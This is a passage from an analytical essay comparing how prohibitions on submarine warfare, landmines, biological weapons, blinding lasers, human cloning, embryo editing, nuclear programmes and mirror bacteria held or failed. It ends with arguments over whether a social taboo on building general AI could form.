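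Dönitz justified this by arguing that merchant ships could be expected to resist. Britain had armed them, told them to report submarines by radio and, on 1 October, announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. His argument stretched the exception for ships that actively resisted. Each British step also made the rule more dangerous to follow, since a submarine that surfaced to warn an armed ship might be shelled or rammed.

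The orders soon went further than this argument could justify. On 18 January 1940 Germany allowed its submarines to sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever "the use of mines can be pretended", but exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. The German command was breaking the rule where it could blame the sinkings on mines, and sparing the neutrals whose anger would have hurt it most. This is how a government would act if it followed the rule only to avoid the consequences of breaking it.

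Britain kept to the prohibition longer. In May 1940, eight months into the war and during the fighting over Norway, the Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark.

The United States abandoned the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare on its first day at war. Joel Ira Holwitt, a naval officer and historian, reconstructed the decision in a 2009 book. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, ordered "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" against Japan, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in Asia, had already given a similar order without consulting anyone. The Naval Submarine League's review of the book adds that Stark had just met briefly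 with President Roosevelt, but that no evidence shows they discussed the policy.

Naval planners and lawyers had debated unrestricted submarine warfare before the admirals ordered it, and a review of *Execute Against Japan* (2016) in the journal *Japan Review* describes American political aims and naval strategy as converging well before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The right of civilian ships to sail unmolested had been a principle of American foreign policy since the country's founding, and Roosevelt had publicly condemned German submarine attacks only three months earlier. His government, more than any other, should have internalized this norm. Perhaps diplomats and voters had, but the officers who would give the order had not, and the order took effect before anyone else could object.

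Pearl Harbor probably raised the gain from sinking merchant ships without warning and lowered the penalty for it, because few Americans would have defended enemy merchant sailors after a surprise attack.

Nor was anyone punished much for the breach afterwards. The Nuremberg tribunal declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his attacks on armed British merchant ships. It found that he had violated the protocol by sinking neutral ships in declared zones and by ordering his crews not to rescue survivors. The judges held that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass. But they did not count these breaches in his sentence, because of the British order and because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that his navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from the first day. The judges accepted one of Germany's excuses and rejected the other, but their ruling came six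 years too late to restrain anyone.

### Why gas stayed unused and submarines did not

The failure of the submarine rules suggests that clear wording and wide support are not enough to make a rule last. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares the prohibitions on submarine attacks, on bombing civilians and on gas to explain why some restraints held in the Second World War and others did not. It rates each prohibition by how precisely it was worded, how long it had lasted and withstood challenge, and how widely governments accepted it. The submarine rules did at least as well on these measures as the ban on gas, while the rules on bombing were vague and never became a treaty. Yet the submarine rules fell almost at once, and the ban on gas held.

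Legro found a better guide in organizational culture, meaning a military service's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, while the British navy was built around battleships and thought of submarines mainly as helpers against other warships. Germany was therefore readier to escalate at sea. Britain was readier to escalate in the air because its air force had based its case for independence on bombing the enemy's homeland, while Germany's was more concerned with supporting the army. No major service on either side had made gas central to its way of fighting, so few senior officers pressed for its use.

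Geography offers a simpler explanation for how the two navies used their submarines. Britain depended on imports and Germany could not challenge its surface fleet, so German submarines had far more to gain from attacking trade. A navy's outlook may partly reflect these circumstances. But Britain also had something to gain, because Germany received Swedish iron ore by sea through Norway. British submarines still largely observed the rules through the first winter.

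Norms can still have influence under Legro's explanation. Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas helped keep armies from building it into their training. If so, part of what Legro credits to military culture was an earlier effect of the norm. The submarine rules had no such effect. Navies built submarines and trained crews throughout the 1930s, although the rules forbade the most effective way to use them, and when war came the boats, habits and plans were in place.

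### A campaign against a weapon that armies used

Unlike gas in 1899, anti-personnel mines were ordinary equipment when campaigners set out to ban them. A mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes near, and it may do so decades after the war. Mines had about 25,000 victims a year in 1999, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which non-governmental groups founded in 1992, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year governments adopted the treaty banning the mines.

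In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price found that campaigners against anti-personnel mines appealed to a rule that armies already professed, the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and so shifted the burden of proof onto the generals who wanted to keep mines. Campaigners also argued that mines had little military value. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of past wars that found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome, and many military commanders endorsed it.

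That second argument probably persuaded governments that the first would not have. But it was a claim about gains and losses, and a new war could discredit it.

The treaty forbids its members to make, store, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Of the 162 members, 157 report having no stocks. A norm against use usually achieves much less. Joining was a real sacrifice for a country such as Finland, which had planned its defence around mines and destroyed about a million of them.

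### The withdrawals

Lithuania first left a treaty on a different weapon, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and then act like mines. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, arguing that the country needed every available means of stopping a Russian attack. The exit took effect on 6 March 2025. No state had left the convention before. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so complying with the ban had not yet been a burden.

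Twelve days later, on 18 March, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. Finland followed in April. A withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice.

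| State | Joined | Parliament voted to leave | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | June 2025 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that more countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania voted to leave by 107 to none, and Finland by 157 to 18.

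The governments justified their decisions on military grounds. Russia, which is not a member, has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and the Estonian foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that limiting Estonia's own weapons "would put us at a disadvantage", according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had used almost three million mines on its border at the start of the invasion and had significantly delayed the Russians. "It just turned out that these mines were needed," she said, in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. She was defending a decision she supported, so her account does not establish how much the mines achieved, but it does show that Polish lawmakers no longer believed the Red Cross study.

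The ministers also wanted their withdrawal from the treaty to be noticed. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence described the joint recommendation as a strategic message that the four countries would use every possibility to defend themselves. Leaving sends a stronger message when the treaty is respected, because a government that accepts criticism in order to leave shows how serious it is. The disapproval that should have discouraged the four countries from leaving therefore made leaving more useful to them.

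Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty during its war with Russia, because a state that is at war when its six-month notice of withdrawal ends remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty during the fighting. Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not permit suspension and that Ukraine has violated it by producing and laying new mines, some of them dropped by drones.

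The drafters presumably meant this clause to keep states in the treaty when they would most want to use mines. It also gives a threatened state a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as five of Russia's neighbours did.

### Who stayed

Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Constructivists would point out that Norway hosted the negotiations in 1997 and that the treaty is part of its reputation as a humanitarian power. However, Norway also has less use for mines, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres of thinly populated Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

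Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026 in the middle of an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Danger alone evidently does not decide whether a state accepts the ban. But Lebanon has never produced or exported mines, and many thousands of its people live near uncleared ones, so it had more to gain from the treaty than from the weapon. Membership does not always mean restraint either, since Greece remains a member but has violated the treaty by not destroying its stockpile.

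The five states that left may never have internalized the norm. Their conduct before 2022 suggests that they joined when doing so required fairly little sacrifice, and that they saw the treaty partly as a condition of respectability. They joined between 2003 and 2012, before Russia seized Crimea, and the two most reluctant joined last. JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) reports that Poland had long-standing reservations. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined the cluster munitions treaty. The five parliaments later debated mines as a question of military need, which someone who considered mines ruled out would have refused to do.

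The norm still had some effect. The five waited three years after the invasion before moving to leave the treaty, and the Finnish army has said that if it must use mines, it will map them precisely and plan their removal. Human Rights Watch lists none of the five among the states that laid mines in the latest period. But Poland appears to be producing or developing mines again, and Finland, Latvia and Lithuania intend to make or buy them.

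### Cost, closed option and argument

The cost model best fits the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. The gain from leaving rose sharply, and the states where it rose most left. The penalty was small. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that at least 22 of the more than 160 member states responded to the withdrawals, as did the UN secretary-general and over 100 Nobel laureates. Leaving together also spread the blame. The model predicts that other states will follow a lightly penalised breach, such as Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty. Simone Wisotzki, a peace researcher in Frankfurt, fears that other members in extreme danger will follow the European precedent. By November 2026 no state outside Russia's neighbourhood had done so, and three had joined. But most members have no powerful enemy on their border, so their gain from leaving has not risen and their commitment has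 not been tested in the same way.

The contestation view better explains how governments went about it. Ukraine claimed an exception for a state under attack and did not wait for others to accept it. The five professed their commitment to humanitarian law and maintained, in effect, that a careful army can lay mines responsibly. On this argument, the wrong lies in how people use the weapon rather than in the weapon itself, which was also Dulles's position on nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

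Neither case contains a clear example of a government that refused a large gain because it thought the act wrong. Norway comes closest, but it had the least to gain of Russia's neighbours in the treaty. The two cases differ mainly in how governments abandoned the rules. In the 1930s, Germany broke the submarine rules, which had no expiry date, while claiming to keep them. In the 2020s, five democracies openly and lawfully withdrew from the mine treaty, which allowed members to leave.

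The same five states have stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Russia has been accused of breaking it in Ukraine, in a war they fear will spread. They may regard gas as unthinkable, but they may also be giving up little by forgoing it, as they once did by forgoing mines. Gas would do little for a small army facing troops with gas masks and a much larger arsenal, whereas mines would slow an invasion.

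## Prohibitions on making something before it has done harm

The land mine treaty banned making mines as well as laying them, but campaigners won it only after mines had maimed people for decades. The 1899 gas declaration came before any army had gas shells, but it covered only their use. Prohibitions on making something that has not yet hurt anyone are rarer. The nearest examples concern biological weapons, blinding lasers, human cloning and genome editing, and the nuclear weapons that many states could have built. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to establish a similar prohibition on making a kind of bacterium that no one has yet made.

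### Biological weapons

The Japanese army killed thousands of people by spreading plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, so biological weapons had done harm before the later ban. But the United States promised the Japanese scientists immunity in exchange for their data, and few people outside China learned of the attacks, so the memory of them did little to bring about the ban. Disgust at biological weapons also predated the attacks. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol had extended the prohibition on gas to "bacteriological" warfare, which no army had yet tried on a large scale.

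The ban on making biological weapons began with one government's decision. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks, remarking that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". American tests at sea in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could work over large areas, but the United States could do without them. The biologist Matthew Meselson and others had argued to officials that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from a cheap method of mass killing, and that American work on it would show poorer countries how to develop one.

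The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can grow the same bacteria in the same tanks, and the Convention provides no inspectors to tell them apart. In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection scheme that other governments had drafted, partly because inspections might expose commercial and defence secrets. Coe and Vaynman give the same reason for why arms control is rare in general.

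The Soviet Union helped write the Convention, and within about two years of signing it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons made from plague, anthrax and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn.

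In the repeated game described earlier, with T at 5, a d of 0.5 was enough to sustain restraint when each side noticed a breach within a year. The first senior Soviet scientist to defect reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Convention took effect. A government that expects to hide a breach for that long needs a d of about 0.95 to hold back. Moscow's conduct is roughly what the cost model predicts.

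The norm still affected how the Soviet Union cheated. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. This belief let scientists who had trained as doctors accept the work as self-defence, a competing duty and not simply a breach of the norm. The United States did not rebuild its own arsenal after learning of the Soviet one. It may have held back because it had ruled the weapons out, or because it had nuclear weapons and no use for anthrax. No government today says that it has biological weapons or a right to them. The norm explains this well, but it did not stop the Soviet programme, the largest in history.

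### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could build portable ones that would burn a soldier's retina. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered eye doctors and military experts to discuss these blinding weapons, and Human Rights Watch publicised American projects. In October 1995, before any army had openly used such weapons in battle, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against them.

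Supporters of the ban on blinding laser weapons argued that permanent blindness is crueler than war requires, because doctors can do nothing for the victim. Some officers replied that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. Defenders of gas had made a similar argument in the 1920s, and governments prohibited both weapons anyway.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and forbids governments to transfer them. It does not forbid anyone to make them, so it is weaker evidence of a taboo on making weapons than its reputation suggests. It also permits lasers that dazzle temporarily, and blindness as a side effect of lawful uses such as range-finding. A government could secretly design an apparently lawful laser to blind people, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

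Armies gave up little under the protocol, because they could already shoot a soldier they were able to blind, and goggles can block a laser whose wavelength is known. But the weapon had some use. The American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, until the Pentagon cancelled it that autumn, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale. Without the campaign, several armies would probably have bought such weapons, since they were light and fairly cheap. The case resembles the version of the cost model in which T is small and a modest penalty decides the outcome. The protocol has not yet been tested with a laser that would win a battle.

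### Cloned and edited children

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Within a year UNESCO had declared the cloning of human beings contrary to human dignity, and the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against it for signature. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty then failed because some governments also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005.

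Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. A sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. The prohibition came before any harm to people and has apparently held, but hardly anyone needs a clone, and the deaths among cloned animals would frighten most parents and doctors. Cloning shows that revulsion can produce a ban quickly when people give up little by accepting it.

Editing the genes of an embryo is a harder test for such prohibitions, because some couples badly want it. The changes pass to the child's own descendants, so scientists call this heritable or germline editing. According to UN News (2015), UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed heritable edits in 2015, three years before anyone was known to have made them, because they would endanger the equal dignity of human beings and "renew eugenics". But the statement reproduced by CSSP-JNU (2018), the blog of a science policy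 centre in Delhi, describes the committee's moratorium as lasting "at least as long as the safety and effectiveness of procedures remain unproven". Improving the technique would weaken the safety objection but not the one based on dignity.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked without publicity, with a small team and ordinary fertility methods, and outsiders learned of his work only after the births. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including some of the inventors of the editing technique, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, and *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports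 that the practice is illegal in 70 countries. By Price's standard the breach strengthened the norm, because others condemned him and nobody is known to have repeated what he did.

The technique has since improved. He used a tool that cuts both strands of the DNA, which can cause large unintended changes and sometimes the loss of a chromosome. Newer "base editing" changes a single letter, and in 2026 researchers used it to edit early human embryos far more precisely. Amander Clark, a biologist not involved in the work, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter", and that the new work had made it a possibility again.

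Companies had already begun to prepare. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to increase intelligence and strength. It also names three start-ups with ambitions in the field. A month earlier, three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium. One of the start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics.

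Tie accepts that safety has to come first, but she told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that if the technology proves safe, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". She hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering such experiments. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit challenge the ethical case against making it heritable. Both arguments offer conditions under which the prohibition would no longer apply, as the contestation view predicts, without defending what He did.

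It is less clear how many people would benefit from embryo editing. Parents who carry a disease gene can usually make several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose a healthy one. According to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely says that editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of them. But choosing can fail. One Californian couple had three rounds of treatment, and only three of their eight usable embryos lacked the father's mutation. The larger market may be for enhancement. Tie says she does not want that, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, suspects it is the companies' real purpose.

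Breaking the ban quietly would be fairly easy, since fertility clinics exist in most countries and an edited baby looks like any other. R. Alta Charo, a law professor, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". He Jiankui showed in 2018 that a small team could attempt heritable editing, so the norm has probably delayed it more than incentives alone would have. It is doubtful that the norm can keep doing so once the safety objection weakens. TecnoAndroid reported that a European survey published in July 2026 already found more people for editing embryos than against it.

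### Nuclear programmes begun and given up

The nuclear weapons programmes that states abandoned had hurt almost nobody, though most states considered building the bomb only after it had destroyed two cities. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of them later abandoned. If the count includes the nine states that have the weapons today, between 71 and 76 percent ended without a lasting arsenal. These percentages are less encouraging than they seem because they group states that only discussed a bomb with South Africa, which built six and dismantled them.

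In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee asks why Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany did not acquire nuclear weapons. She argues that the movement against the spread of these weapons, centred on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed how officials valued them, and she borrows three mechanisms from social psychology. Persuasion changes what officials want. Under social conformity, they still see the attraction of the bomb but give it up to win approval or avoid censure. Under identification, they follow a state they admire or wish to resemble. Only persuasion could bring officials close to no longer considering the bomb at all, because restraint through conformity depends on how others will react.

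Sweden is some of the best evidence for her argument. It was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union, and had the scientists and reactors. In the 1950s its military leaders wanted nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Campaigners, many of them women in the governing Social Democratic party, opposed the plan, public support fell, and Sweden signed the treaty in 1968. A rationalist can reply that Swedish officials also came to doubt that a small arsenal would make the country safer, and expected some American protection despite their neutrality. Egypt is weaker evidence. It ratified the treaty in 1981, when most governments already believed that neighbouring Israel had the bomb, but it lacked the industry to build one soon and was reluctant to lose American aid.

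Norms played little part in other cases. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes, and both depended on it for their defence. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that, alliances aside, leaders whose hold on power depends on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would drive both away. In polls since 2022, about seven in ten South Koreans have favoured a national bomb. Many of them may be horrified by nuclear war, but they do not consider building the weapon unthinkable.

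Nuclear weapons are hard to make, which helped the prohibition. A state needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants, rare skills and years of work, and inspectors can look for all of these. The treaty also drew a clear line by recognising as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a device before 1967. Iraq and Libya still ran secret programmes as members of the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Incentives, including American protection and pressure, probably account for more of the abandoned programmes than moral belief does. Rublee's evidence matters most for states like Sweden, which had the means to build a weapon and no ally to forbid it.

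### Bacteria that nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost only one form of each. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), amino acids are almost all left-handed and sugars are right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some of these may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium built entirely from mirror-image molecules would be "mirror life". Immune systems and the microbes that prey on bacteria might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread with little to stop it.

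In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts that several of them had seen making one as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. "We should not be making mirror life," she said in a report republished by GMWatch.

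These scientists gave up something they wanted, although no disaster had occurred and no law required it. They did so because of what they had learned about the consequences, so the same reasoning would let them resume the work if someone showed convincingly that a mirror bacterium could never leave the laboratory. Their view also has not spread far enough to be a taboo. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) find in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that few people outside specialist circles have heard of the subject.

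Governments have taken only small steps against mirror life. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Institutions that fail to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. According to a footnote, only a new law could cover every American laboratory, and the policy does not restrict most purely computational design. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagreed about whether one should.

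A United Nations University policy brief proposes a fairly clear line at replication, because mirror molecules carry little risk and an organism that copies itself carries an extreme one. Scientists could keep the useful drugs and forgo only the organism, so almost everyone would lose little from the ban. But the ban has to work every time. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a July 2026 study in which the research organisation RAND expects that some people might still try to make the organism, because they dismiss the danger, believe they can control it or want a weapon. The materials are available worldwide and there are few early warning signs. After the Soviet breach, other governments could still protest and negotiate, but a single mirror bacterium might cause harm that negotiation could not undo.

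### Whether states gave up only what they could spare

Lists of technologies that people chose not to build can make restraint look easier than it is. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, of which 80 are of little use and 20 are very useful. They drop 60 of the 80, mostly because of cost, and 2 of the 20. A historian would then count 62 cases of restraint, although governments gave up only one in ten of the very useful technologies. These numbers are invented, but several entries on Maas's list plausibly belong with the 60. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and it is hard to imagine a target for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

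Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction. He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that exist. People also tend to assume that a project would never have worked once a state has dropped it. He accepts that many projects did end because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, or because institutions quarrelled, and he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. He also claims that the record of restraint is better than rational interests would lead one to expect, but supporting this would require an estimate of those interests for each case, which his essay does not give.

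A prohibition can also make a technology look less useful than it would have become. AI Impacts found that public opposition and regulation after about 1970 kept nuclear power from getting cheaper with experience, as most technologies do. Opponents of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but that is partly because they blocked the experiments. For years climate scientists avoided studying the idea. After the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, so the taboo had depended heavily on one respected person's silence.

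Society might gain trillions of dollars a year from cooling the planet, but no single company could collect that money. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would profit the main reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting temptation. The best evidence therefore comes from people who had the means, expected to gain personally and said so before the decision, like the Swedish officers of the 1950s and the couples who now want their embryos edited. In Maas's account, unilateral restraint was also easier when a project took many steps and earned nothing along the way, which is not the case for AI. The table shows how the cases differ.

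| Case | What drew the line | How useful to those who could make it | Who could make it | Could a breach stay secret? | What best explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Purpose, which outsiders cannot see | Moderately, but less to nuclear powers | Many states | Yes, for many years | Payoffs for renouncing and for cheating; the norm for the denials |
| Blinding lasers | A design meant to blind permanently; making them stays legal | Slightly | Any advanced arms industry | Making yes, wide use no | A norm strong enough for a small gain |
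| Human cloning | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo | Hardly at all | Perhaps a few specialist teams | For a time | Revulsion, with little to resist |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Very, to a few families; perhaps to many if it enhances | Small teams with a fertility clinic | Yes | A norm that rests partly on safety and is now in dispute |
| Abandoned nuclear programmes | A treaty, with inspectors watching uranium and plutonium | Very, to states with a dangerous enemy | A few dozen industrial states | For some years, at great expense | Mostly alliances, pressure and cost; the norm in some states |
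| Mirror bacteria | The ability to replicate | Slightly, since mirror molecules stay available | Nobody yet; later a few laboratories | Probably, until release | Fear of the consequences; no temptation so far |

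## Arguments over whether a taboo on building general AI could form

Nobody has yet earned anything from mirror bacteria, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI because they expect to earn a great deal from it. A taboo on building general AI would therefore have to form among people who already want it, as the norm against land mines did among armies that already used them. Some people think this could happen because moral disapproval has held back other technologies. Skeptics reply that people admire AI's makers and benefit from using it every day, that it has caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, and that nobody agrees on what a ban would forbid.

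### Shaming the people who do the work

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made an unusually bold case for a taboo in a 2023 essay. He argued that forecasters think mostly about how hard general AI is to build and too little about whether people will still be willing to build it. He predicted that if the public came to see AI research as evil, talented researchers would leave for well-paid fields without the stigma, such as computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI companies as some now avoid tobacco and weapons makers. Banks, landlords and chip suppliers would stop dealing with them, and governments would find it easy to pass laws that neighbours and colleagues would help to enforce.

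Miller expected the anger to come from harms that AI causes long before it is general. Unemployed lawyers and programmers would have the time and education to organise, and sexual uses of AI or killings by hacked cars and drones would disgust people who had never thought about superintelligence. He also thought AI researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to admiration.

They are also few. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people able to contribute to the most advanced research at thousands or tens of thousands. It is a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants a halt. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Unlike the norm against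 slavery, a stigma would not have to change the conduct of millions of people.

Mere doubt about whether a technology is legal can also keep investors away. Maas recounts on Verfassungsblog that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries, because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

One reader objected that Miller's reasoning would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games, which offended many people and are now everywhere. Anger at present-day AI may also be aimed at something other than general AI. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that American voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 elections, but mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Miller answers that moral disgust spreads by contact, so one shameful product makes the whole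 company shameful. That does happen, but a town that objects to a data centre for these local reasons has no complaint left once the data centre moves elsewhere.

Stigma may also drive out the researchers most inclined to listen to warnings. Miller himself observes that researchers in stigmatised fields tend to be stubborn and thick-skinned because the others have left, and the same could happen in AI. And a stigma in one country may just move the work to another. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

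### Useful technologies that people turned down

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives better evidence that disapproval can stop something useful. It summarises case studies by the research group AI Impacts, which covered nuclear power, cooling the planet, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the ordinary way.

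Korzekwa concludes that social attitudes towards a technology and its regulation are "a strong determinant" of whether anyone pursues it. He suspects that if Pfizer had defied the rules and infected volunteers, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps ceased to exist. This effect is stronger because people blame regulators who approve something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames those who refuse something that would have saved lives. Regulators therefore tend towards refusal, however large the benefit.

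Korzekwa himself says the comparison with AI is weaker than it first appears. An AI company can charge for what it does, unlike a company that cooled the planet, and thousands of people have already built careers in AI. The dangers of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so a norm that stopped half of them would remove about half the danger. But if a single general AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that stopped half of such systems would not prevent that danger.

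### Prestige and everyday use

Governments boast about leading in AI, whereas a government that used poison gas would be ashamed to admit it. The Trump administration treats advanced AI as a contest with China, according to Landes. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions, including the reputational cost of going ahead, and finds conditions for restraint less favorable for AI on all of them. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits. But no established norm forbade those drones, so the episode shows how fast armies adopt a useful weapon and is little evidence of how a taboo would fare.

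Supporters of a taboo can reply that attitudes change, as they did towards poison gas. But the nuclear case supports the doubters, because owning the bomb still marks a state as a great power even though using it became shameful. A taboo on general AI would have to make owning it shameful too.

A taboo would also be hard to form because people like using AI. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Hardly anyone outside an army ever had a use for mustard gas, so banning it took nothing away from ordinary life.

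Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, answers that people could keep nearly all of these benefits. He would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality and high intelligence. "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three could keep improving medicine, science and education. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep using existing models and let companies develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) adds that a clear ban might make researchers who prefer other kinds of AI less hostile to regulation by giving them a respectable place to work.

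This works well for a system that reads medical scans. It is less convincing for chatbots, because people value them largely for their generality and companies are adding autonomy gradually. A user offered a slightly more capable assistant will probably not feel that its makers have done something monstrous. If the forbidden system is released as a new version of a product people already like, campaigners will need to explain why that version is different in kind.

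### No Hiroshima to point to

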